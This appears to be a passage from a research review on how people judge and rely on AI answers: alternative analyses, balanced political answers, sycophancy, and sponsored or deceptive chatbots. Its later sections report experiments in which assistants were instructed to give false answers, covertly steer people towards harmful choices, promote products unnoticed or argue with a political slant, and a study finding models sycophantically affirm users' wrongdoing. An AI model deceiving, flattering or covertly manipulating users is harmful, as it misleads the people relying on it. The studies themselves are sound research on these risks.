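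Even a correct answer can mislead if it depends on an assumption the reader doesn't notice. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an AI agent for the price of a school trip to an aquarium. The agent finds the price for state residents, and the teacher confirms that it matches the website. She later has to pay a surcharge because the agent had wrongly assumed that all the pupils lived in the state. She might have caught the problem if she had seen the non-resident price beside the resident one.

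Showing alternatives gives people more to think about, but that extra effort isn't always wasted. The researchers measured three kinds of cognitive load:

- **Intrinsic load** comes from the complexity of the task itself.
- **Extraneous load** comes from the way the information is presented.
- **Germane load** is the productive effort that goes into learning.

For someone planning a train journey, comparing several connections creates intrinsic load, and reading a badly printed timetable creates extraneous load. Working out that the fast trains always leave on the hour creates germane load, but makes the next journey easier to plan. Participants rated each kind of load with five questionnaire items on a scale from 1 to 9. Psychologists are still refining the concept of germane load, so it is harder to interpret than the other two.

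The 48 participants had some knowledge of statistics. Each considered whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses of the same data. The analyses differed in choices such as the statistical model, and some showed a positive relationship while others showed a negative one.

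Participants used a slider to record their beliefs before and after seeing the results. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other they saw either three analyses (the lowest, middle and highest) or all nine.

The researchers measured reliance by the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards a result as a share of the distance to it:

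(final belief − first belief) / (displayed result − first belief).

Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 50 and ends at 30 has given that result a weight of 20/40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the result, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. The table shows the estimated effect of seeing several analyses instead of one.

| Measure | Change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
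| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Distance between final belief and the median result, in standard deviations | −0.95 | −1.78 to −0.10 |
| Seconds spent on the results | +138 | +103 to +173 |
| Intrinsic load (1 to 9) | +0.67 | +0.24 to +1.09 |
| Extraneous load (1 to 9) | +0.41 | +0.01 to +0.80 |
| Germane load (1 to 9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to +0.51 |

People relied less on extreme results when they saw alternatives, but they spent over two minutes longer and found the task harder. The rise in productive effort was small and may have been due to chance. Their final estimates had almost the same margin of uncertainty as when they saw only one analysis. Many seem to have moved their estimates towards the middle without concluding that the data left the question open.

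In their comments on the conflicting analyses, seven participants described becoming less certain, five said they settled on the median, and four said they looked for the one correct analysis, although there wasn't one. One chose the analysis that best matched what they already believed.

Showing people nine analyses seemed to reduce their reliance on extreme results a little more than showing three did, but it also seemed to increase intrinsic cognitive load and slightly reduce germane load. None of these differences was clear, because each group had only 24 people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues see a small sample of alternatives as a promising compromise.

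About two thirds of participants preferred the display with alternatives, despite the extra effort. One person liked being able to "critically think" about why the AI had chosen a method. Another wanted the AI to recommend one analysis but still show the others. People seldom came up with alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six suggested a specific change to the analysis.

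The experiment probably overstates how much alternatives help, because the single analysis was always extreme. An ordinary AI answer might already be close to the median, leaving less for the alternatives to correct. People became less attached to one finding, but they may not have become more accurate, because the median isn't necessarily the truth.

### When a second answer helps

How much a reader learns from comparing two answers depends on whether the answers contain the same mistakes. Suppose two chatbots answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 90 right. The table compares a case where their errors are independent with one where the second chatbot repeats seven of the first one's ten errors.

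| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the answers conflict | 18 | 6 |
| The first chatbot's errors that a conflict reveals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Share of matching answers that are right | 99% | 93% |

If the chatbots' errors are independent, a reader could check only the 18 conflicts and still catch nine of the first chatbot's ten mistakes. If most of the errors are shared, she has fewer conflicts to check, but matching answers are hardly more reliable than a single answer. Repeated answers from one model are likely to share errors if the model has learned something false, and so are answers from different models trained on the same data.

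The conflicts are much less useful if she can't check which answer is right. When two equally accurate chatbots disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right half the time. If she picks one at random, she gets 90 of the 100 questions right on average, the same as if she had read only the first chatbot. She has read twice as much and learned only which answers to doubt. That is still valuable if she can put off the decision or ask an expert, but it is mostly a burden if she has to choose at once. A third chatbot with independent errors would help, because the majority answer would be right 97% of the time.

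In the first case, the two answers also match 82 times out of 100, so most of the second answers only repeat the first. A system could compare the answers itself and show the reader the second only when it differs. She would then have to deal with 18 conflicts and could accept the other 82 answers with little risk. If the errors were mostly shared, the same system would show her only six conflicts, and seven of the other 94 answers would be wrong.

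## Experiments on balanced and one-sided answers to political questions

When a political question depends on values, researchers can't score an answer as right or wrong, so they test balanced and one-sided answers mainly by asking people whether they approve of the answers, trust them or think they favour one party.

### Maximum equal approval

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw on research into mediation to argue that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides in a conflict. They therefore define a neutral answer to a contested question of values as one that people on opposing sides approve of as much as possible and about equally. They call this maximum equal approval.

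Suppose a chatbot could give five answers to the fluoride question, and supporters and opponents of fluoridation rate their approval of each from 0 to 1. The ratings in the table are invented.

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for fluoridation | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The case against | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Both sides, clearly written | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
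| Both sides, vaguely written | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Refusal to answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The first step is to discard every answer for which another answer pleases one side more and the other side no less. This removes the refusal, because both sides prefer any of the other answers, and the vague answer, because both sides prefer the clear one. The remaining three answers form the Pareto frontier, which means that switching from one of them to another answer cannot please one side more without pleasing the other less.

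The second step is to choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval scores. In this case, that is the clear balanced answer. The refusal and the vague answer have no gap, but they don't count as neutral because both sides would have preferred another answer.

In theory, there is only one point of maximum equal approval, because along the frontier more approval from one side always means less from the other. In practice, researchers can test only a few answers and may find none that both sides rate equally, so they choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' ratings.

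A weakness of this definition is that the result depends on how harshly each side grades. If opponents of fluoridation distrusted AI and scored every answer 0.20 lower, the clear balanced answer would have a gap of 0.25. The case against fluoridation would score 0.45 and 0.55, a gap of only 0.10, so this one-sided answer would count as the neutral one. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that one side might distrust AI more, but the two sides in their study gave balanced answers almost the same average score.

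### Ratings of 1,600 political answers

The researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and carbon taxes. They used a standard survey question on each issue to decide which side a participant was on. Most participants were on the liberal side of some issues and the conservative side of others.

They then took ten questions about each issue from Reddit posts and lightly edited them. Some were neutral ("What are your opinions on gun control?") and others were loaded ("Why isn't affirmative action racist?"). Each question received eight answers of about 150 words, making 1,600 answers in total. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and one balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short opening, a paragraph for each side and a closing paragraph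 on the trade-offs. The two sides' paragraphs were equally long, and each side came first half the time.

In the study, 7,434 Americans each rated four answers on different issues, without knowing which model had written them. They used a five-point scale to show how much they agreed with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted these ratings to scores from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree) and published the results as a dataset called PARETO. The table shows average approval from people on the more conservative and more liberal side of each issue.

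| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side scored the balanced answer 0.06 (about 8%) lower than the answer that argued its own case, and 0.21 higher than the answer that argued the opposite case. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, while no other answer did so on more than three. Measuring the imbalance by the ratio of the scores, or by the score of the less satisfied side, also gave 12 issues.

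Conservatives preferred the balanced answer to every model's default answer, but liberals rated it slightly below GPT's default and about the same as the defaults of Claude, Gemini and Llama. A developer who switched to balanced answers might therefore raise conservatives' ratings considerably without raising liberals' ratings.

On some issues, approval of the balanced answer fell much more than average, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues don't specify whether these figures are shares of the original score or points on the scale, but either way the abortion figure is several times the usual loss. They attribute the large losses to participants disapproving of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin."

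Participants also rated answers to loaded questions lower than answers to neutral ones, especially when the models gave their default answers. But the researchers assigned questions at random, so a supporter of gun control might have rated the answer to an opponent's angry question. The averages don't show how people would react to a balanced answer if they had asked the loaded question themselves. They might approve less than the participants did, because they would already have made clear which answer they wanted.

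### Complaints about clarity and false balance

Participants strongly disliked 4% of balanced answers, compared with 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones. Strong dislike here means an average score of 0.25 or less across the seven statements. Stray and colleagues also asked participants to explain what they liked or disliked, and used an LLM to sort the comments. The table shows how often three complaints appeared in comments about strongly disliked answers.

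| Complaint | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| False balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| One-sided or unbalanced | 49% | 60% | 45% |

People who disliked a balanced answer were more likely than others to call it unclear or to object that it treated unequal positions as equal. But few people made these complaints. If the eight kinds of answer came up equally often, participants rated about 3,700 balanced answers and strongly disliked about 150. About 30 people would then have complained about clarity and 15 about false balance, or 0.8% and 0.4% of everyone who read a balanced answer. The shares for default answers are almost the same, at 0.7% and 0.4%.

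The LLM's sorting of comments was also imperfect. It labeled some comments about one-sided answers as complaints of false balance, which is hard to explain unless it misread those comments or applied the label loosely.

The complaint that balanced answers were one-sided is more surprising, because each side had a paragraph of the same length. Stray and colleagues mention the "hostile media effect", a well-established finding that could explain it. People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them. Some participants may also have thought the AI chose weak arguments for their side.

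Balanced answers seem to have been somewhat harder to read. Among people who strongly liked an answer, 72% praised the clarity of the balanced ones, compared with 82% for default answers and 87% for one-sided ones. The word limit probably contributed, since balanced answers had to fit two arguments into the space that one-sided answers used for one. Readers with more time might find longer balanced answers clearer.

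### What a single rating leaves open

People who approved of an answer were also more likely to agree that they could trust the AI and would use it again. Stray and colleagues take this as a sign that a neutral chatbot could succeed commercially. The evidence is indirect, because participants never chose between chatbots. They rated short, assigned answers to questions they hadn't asked, and they couldn't send follow-up messages. Someone who approves of a balanced answer may still move to a chatbot that agrees with her. Participants also had no occasion to check anything, so the experiment can't show whether hearing two sides makes people look for evidence or feel that they have already seen enough.

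A trial in Germany shows that people can be willing to use a political chatbot without fully trusting it. Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, had 331 people use a chatbot to prepare for the 2024 European Parliament election. It ran on GPT-4o, answered questions and compared the user's opinions with the parties' policies. Many participants didn't trust the chatbot because LLMs can give false information and it didn't disclose its sources, yet most were willing to use a similar one again. They may have valued its simple explanations enough to accept some doubt about the content. Participants leaned left and had a median age of 30, so other voters might respond differently.

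### Slant and missing viewpoints

An answer can also seem neutral because readers can't tell which party it favours. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall studied this in 2025 by showing 10,007 Americans pairs of political answers from 24 LLMs, without naming the models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), participants made 180,126 evaluations across 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They thought Google's models were the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Stanford's business school reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning.

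The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. The new answers seemed less slanted, particularly to Republicans, and users reported being more satisfied. So a simple instruction can change how people perceive a model's politics, at least when they compare answers in a study.

The models in PARETO are newer, but GPT's default answers still had the largest gap in approval, at 0.12 in favour of liberals. Grok's had the smallest, at 0.01, but neither side liked them much. Grok would rank best on a test of slant alone, although people on both sides preferred Claude's default answers to Grok's. Grok's default answers reached the Pareto frontier on only one of the 20 issues.

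Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured what share of viewpoints an answer includes. Their OvertonScore is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate. An answer that includes two of five such viewpoints has a coverage of 0.4. In a study with 1,208 Americans, 60 questions and eight LLMs, the models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, so they left out more viewpoints than they covered. The researchers also built an automated version of the test, which ranked answers in much the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.88.

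Covering more viewpoints doesn't necessarily make an answer seem more neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate LLMs, summarises the Overton study as finding a moderate negative correlation between covering more viewpoints and seeming neutral, and takes this as evidence that including many viewpoints differs from producing safe, centrist answers. One possible reason for the correlation is that an answer can sound neutral by keeping to the middle and leaving out the opinions people hold most strongly.

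Stray and colleagues object that adding a viewpoint to an answer always raises its OvertonScore, even if the addition annoys some readers or makes the answer too long. Their own balanced answers are easier to read partly because they leave out everyone who fits neither side. A two-sided answer on fluoride, for example, might leave out residents who would accept fluoridation after a local vote.

### Why people can approve of balance and prefer agreement

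In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 students to discuss whether economic growth helps environmental protection, first with a chatbot and then with a person. The researchers programmed the chatbot, which used the older model GPT-3.5, to respond in one of three ways. The balanced version gave an argument for and an argument against whatever the student said, the reinforcing version always agreed, and the opposing version always disagreed.

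| Chatbot | Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | Students who changed their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% |
| Reinforcing | 5.17 | 33% |
| Opposing | 4.56 | 59% |

Students trusted the opposing chatbot significantly less than either of the others. They trusted the balanced chatbot at least as much as the reinforcing one, which agreed with them, but the small difference between those two could be due to chance. Although students trusted the opposing chatbot least, it changed significantly more minds than the balanced one, counting students who became unsure. It also changed more minds than the reinforcing chatbot, but that difference was not statistically significant.

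The low trust may have come from the opposing chatbot's inconsistency as well as its disagreement. The chatbot always took the other side, so it switched positions when a student came to agree with it. One student found it unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once".

Agreement appealed to people more strongly in experiments on personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In three further experiments with 2,405 participants, people were less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict after a single conversation with a sycophantic AI. Yet they rated the sycophantic answers more highly and trusted the AI more. Cheng and colleagues point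 out that this gives developers an incentive to keep AI sycophantic.

These results are consistent with the approval of balanced political answers. An answer that gives both sides of a policy debate still includes the user's own view, while honest personal advice may require telling users that they are wrong. The Decoder describes someone who asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

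Even on political questions, a small loss of approval can matter when people choose between chatbots. The loss of 0.06 in PARETO would result if about one person in four rated the balanced answer one step lower on the five-point scale and everyone else rated both answers the same. Those people might leave, while the rest would have no reason to prefer either chatbot. The averages can't show how many people would switch.

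The same scores show why a developer might favour agreement. Suppose half of a chatbot's users take the conservative side of an issue and half take the liberal side.

| What the chatbot does | Conservative users | Liberal users | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the liberal case to everyone | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.610 |
| Argues the conservative case to everyone | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.610 |
| Gives everyone both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 |
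| Argues each user's own case | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.745 |

A balanced answer is clearly the most popular choice if everyone has to get the same one, but a chatbot that can tell which side a user is on does better by agreeing with them. Current models already move in that direction. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), which compares models' answers with the range of views in real online discussions, found that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief. Training on users' preferences may strengthen this tendency.

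In PARETO, average agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower for balanced answers than for answers that argued the participant's own side. Participants evidently thought that hearing only their own side was about as fair as hearing both. People who judge fairness this way may want a fair chatbot but choose one that flatters them, without noticing the difference.

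### When the evidence is lopsided

A balanced answer misleads readers when the facts are settled, but it could still score well on a measure based on approval. If a chatbot gave one paragraph to the evidence that the climate is changing and another to the claim that it isn't, people on each side would find their own view in the answer.

Ratings of political slant have a similar problem. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, a forum post that criticises a newspaper's test of AI bias, argues that there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and that most Republicans proudly cited this evidence before Donald Trump led the party. A model that has kept giving the same answer about tariffs may now seem left-wing because the party's position has changed. Developers who change that answer to make it look neutral would be following the party rather than the evidence. However,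 people who accept the evidence on tariffs' economic effects can still disagree about whether protecting an industry is worth the harm.

Stray and colleagues reply to the objection by limiting their definition to questions of value. Their issues include whether to tax companies' carbon emissions but not whether the climate is changing.

Most political questions involve both facts and values. One question in PARETO asks how a minimum wage of $15 an hour "benefits anyone". The answer depends on whether it reduces employment and on how many lost jobs would be acceptable in return for higher pay. An answer that gave each side its preferred facts about jobs might earn more approval but leave readers worse informed.

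Stray and colleagues suggest that an answer should include any position that enough people hold. If an answer has room for k viewpoints, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population would have its view included, so with room for four, a quarter of the population would be enough. This rule is easy to defend where values differ, because it represents people without ranking their values. On factual questions, it would include a popular falsehood and exclude a correct but unpopular view. The researchers argue that suppressing a widely held idea may do more harm than including it, but they would make exceptions, such as for incitement to violence.

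Stray and colleagues also expect that seeking approval from both sides will make models more accurate, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. This could happen when opponents know the subject well. But in the experiments on medical answers and scientific articles, readers missed many of the errors, and a false statement that neither side notices would not lower an answer's approval. Stray and colleagues leave the question to future research. One test would be to put a false claim into one side's paragraph and see whether the other side's approval falls.

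## Experiments on biased, sponsored and deceptive answers

An AI answer can also mislead because somebody wants it to. A company might pay for its products to appear in a chatbot's recommendations, or a developer might give the chatbot a political slant. Suppose the resident who asked about fluoride also asks which water filter to buy. The answer itself might contain warning signs, such as recommending one brand without giving a reason, calling ordinary tap water "toxic", or citing a test that never mentions the filter. Other signs appear outside the answer, such as a "Sponsored" label, a notice that an AI wrote the text, or a warning that the chatbot is biased.

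An inside sign can show her which claim to doubt, but she has to spot it. An outside sign is easier to see but seldom helps her judge whether a particular claim is false. She might notice a sign and trust the chatbot as much as before, or trust it less and buy the filter anyway. Experiments therefore need to measure noticing, trust and acceptance separately.

In most of the experiments below, researchers instructed the assistant to mislead or steer people. The results show how susceptible people are, not how often real chatbots manipulate their users.

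### False answers and false reasons

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) had 917 people answer questions about news videos, such as which gallery thieves broke into at the Louvre in 2025. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For one group, the assistant answered properly for two rounds, then gave plausible but false answers in the third without warning. The videos contradicted these answers, so anyone who watched the relevant part could catch the mistake.

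In the third round, participants with the deceptive assistant skipped the relevant part of the video for 45% of the questions about short videos and 60% of those about long ones. They got only about 20% of these questions right, while people without AI who skipped the relevant part scored about 30 percentage points higher. Participants who had the deceptive assistant but watched the relevant part scored only 5 to 9 points lower than people without AI. They may have been more careful to begin with, since participants chose what to watch.

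People's confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none. But there are signs that a minority became suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 16% of questions when it was deceptive and 8% when it was helpful. The deceptive assistant also saved them no time on short videos, while the helpful one saved about 15% in the same round. Møller and colleagues point out that people had come to trust the assistant over two rounds before it began to deceive them, so the results may not apply to an assistant that is deceptive from the start.

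False answers can be more persuasive when they come with reasons. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a model much older than today's.

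| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief after a wrong verdict | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when the verdict had an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deception. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

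In a comparison they had not planned, Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest this may be because false explanations are more novel or emotional. But people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move towards it than away from it, which could produce the same result.

People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was logically invalid, meaning that it could be true while the verdict was false. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation mentioned a bus tour to publicise a campaign, which wouldn't prove that there was an event of that name. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to recognise faulty arguments, but this would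 not help when an explanation's logic is valid and its facts are invented.

The study's trivia questions are less reliable than its headlines. In one example, the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

### Assistants with hidden aims

An assistant can steer people's decisions over a whole conversation without stating anything obviously false. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an unnecessarily expensive product or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. One assistant was set up to help,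 a second to covertly promote a harmful option, and a third to do the same with a list of psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Purchases: found the assistant helpful | 98% | 87% | 79% |
| Purchases: mentioned a possible ulterior motive | 0% | 13% | 29% |
| Conflicts: switched to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
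| Conflicts: found the assistant helpful | 87% | 86% | 76% |
| Conflicts: mentioned a possible ulterior motive | 3% | 8% | 10% |

These figures come from the paper's main results. Its abstract gives a higher rate, 36%, of harmful switches for purchases with the neutral assistant, which would make the effect of manipulation smaller but still large.

In decisions about purchases, participants mentioned ulterior motives about twice as often when the assistant used tactics as when it didn't, but they switched to harmful options at almost the same rate. More participants may have been suspicious than the table shows, because the researchers didn't ask about motives directly. The decisions were also hypothetical, so participants had less reason to be careful than they would with their own money.

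In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked people whether they had noticed bias in a chatbot. They assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without telling them it might be biased. Participants discussed obscure political topics with it, then acted as a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

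The biased chatbots shifted people's answers in both tasks, often against their own party's usual position. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

About 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised that it was biased, but the researchers found no significant difference between its influence on them and its influence on those who didn't. The study could have missed a modest protective effect because only about 100 people noticed the bias. The researchers also asked about bias after the conversation. A chatbot that argued more forcefully could have been both easier to recognise as biased and more persuasive, which would hide any benefit of noticing.

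### Sponsored recommendations

Advertising gives companies a commercial reason to steer answers. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising in its AI Overviews to desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people in which 65% found advertisements in AI answers unacceptable and 4% found them acceptable. Some worried that they wouldn't notice the advertisements.

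In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this worry with 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Participants used a search engine or one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers had picked a fifth of the displayed books at random to be "sponsored", so these books were no better or worse than the others on average. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

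| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61% | 18% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them unnoticed | 41% | 10% |

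Putting sponsored books first made little difference to what people chose. When the chatbot argued for those books, the share of people choosing them rose by 34 percentage points, yet only 22% of its users reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it favoured, so the main problem was that most people didn't suspect bias at all. The chatbot that tried to hide its bias was less persuasive, but people also detected its bias less often.

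The label and warning were outside signs that helped people identify the promoted books but didn't significantly reduce how often people chose them. The fall of 6 percentage points could be due to chance, but a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the true fall could be as large as 12 points. The groups with and without labels took part in separate studies a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

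Most people failed to identify the promoted books even with "Sponsored" labels on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot argued. Some may also have thought that open advertising didn't count as bias, in which case their detection score understates what they noticed.

It is unclear whether the participants chose badly. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept their book rather than exchange it for a dollar, and the differences between groups were not significant. People seem to have minded the persuasion more than the book itself. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people whose chatbot had promoted books. It fell by only 1 point among people who had used the search engine, and that drop could be due to chance.

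Users could be harmed more when the sponsored product is worse or more expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, after a mild instruction from the company running the chatbot. The test measured what models do when a company asks them to promote something, but again not how often companies ask.

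Disclosing advertisements in a chatbot's replies can lower trust even when many people miss them. In an experiment with 179 people, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that 49% noticed no advertisements even when the chatbot disclosed them. Participants often noticed that a reply mentioned a product but didn't recognize this as advertising. They rated replies with undisclosed advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements. When the chatbot disclosed the advertisements, participants found it less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that measures only satisfaction would therefore have a reason to make its disclosures hard to notice.

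### Labels and warnings

A label identifying text as AI-generated gives readers less information than a sponsorship disclosure, because it doesn't mention a motive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an argument written by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who the author was.

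Nearly everyone (95%) who saw the AI label believed it. But the label had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the argument was, whether they would share it or how much it changed their minds. On average, the arguments raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a plausible range of about 2 points either way, so the study rules out a large effect.

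This doesn't mean readers failed to protect themselves. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the arguments, so readers had no false claims to reject. The word "expert" may also have offset any distrust of AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, reports mixed results. In one study it covers, people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a person. In another, people thought an AI author was less competent but judged the advice just as good and were as willing to use it.

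Warning people that an assistant is biased is more direct, but it may not work either. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a social issue while an assistant suggested how to continue their sentences, always favouring one side. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice the bias or its influence. Warning people before they wrote, or telling them about the bias afterwards, did not reduce the effect. The work builds on *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which biased suggestions changed what 1,506 people wrote about social media and their stated opinions of it.

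In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says the result surprised the researchers because warnings and debriefings had protected people from misinformation in earlier studies. Writing may be different because people take part in making the argument. The suggestions influenced people more during writing than when shown as ordinary text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with such assistants shift from coming up with ideas to judging and developing the AI's. A warning might lead a writer to reject a suggestion she dislikes, but it won't supply the ideas she would have had without the suggestion.

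Another warning did clearly make ChatGPT less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans each discuss with ChatGPT an economic belief that they held but most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The stronger version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

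| | No warning | Stronger warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0 to 4) | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| Participants who abandoned the belief entirely | 34% | 22% |

The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and the milder one by 23%. People who saw the stronger warning also trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general, by 0.10 standard deviations, and were less willing to have such a conversation again. They wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT rather than disengaging, which suggests that the warning made them defend their beliefs.

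The most effective warning in these studies made people less likely to accept claims that most economists consider correct. The finding also shows how a warning could be used to manipulate people. A politician who wants voters to ignore a chatbot's fact-checking could accuse it of favouring the other party, whether or not that is true.

Williams-Ceci's participants may have ignored their warning because it did not present the AI as an opponent, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning implied that ChatGPT was one. The tasks also differed, and a chatbot that openly disagrees is easier to argue with than a suggested ending for one's own sentence. An experiment that gave the same warning in both tasks could separate these explanations.

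### Why noticing may not protect people

A general warning has the same weakness as a randomly placed hedge. It makes a reader who can't check the assistant's claims accept fewer of them, but the ones she accepts are no more likely to be sound. If a tenth of the claims are misleading, she gives up about nine sound claims for every misleading one she avoids. The warning helps a reader more if it leads her to check the claims, as watching the videos helped people in the experiment by Møller and colleagues.

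A "Sponsored" label is more specific, since it marks a particular product, but it doesn't cover what the chatbot said about the others. In the book experiment, the models often added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them in a few flat words. Conversations with more of this were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, although the researchers didn't control how the models argued, so they can't be sure this was the cause. Such caveats look just like honest hedges, so even a reader who distrusts the praise for the sponsored book may be left with a poor impression of the alternatives.

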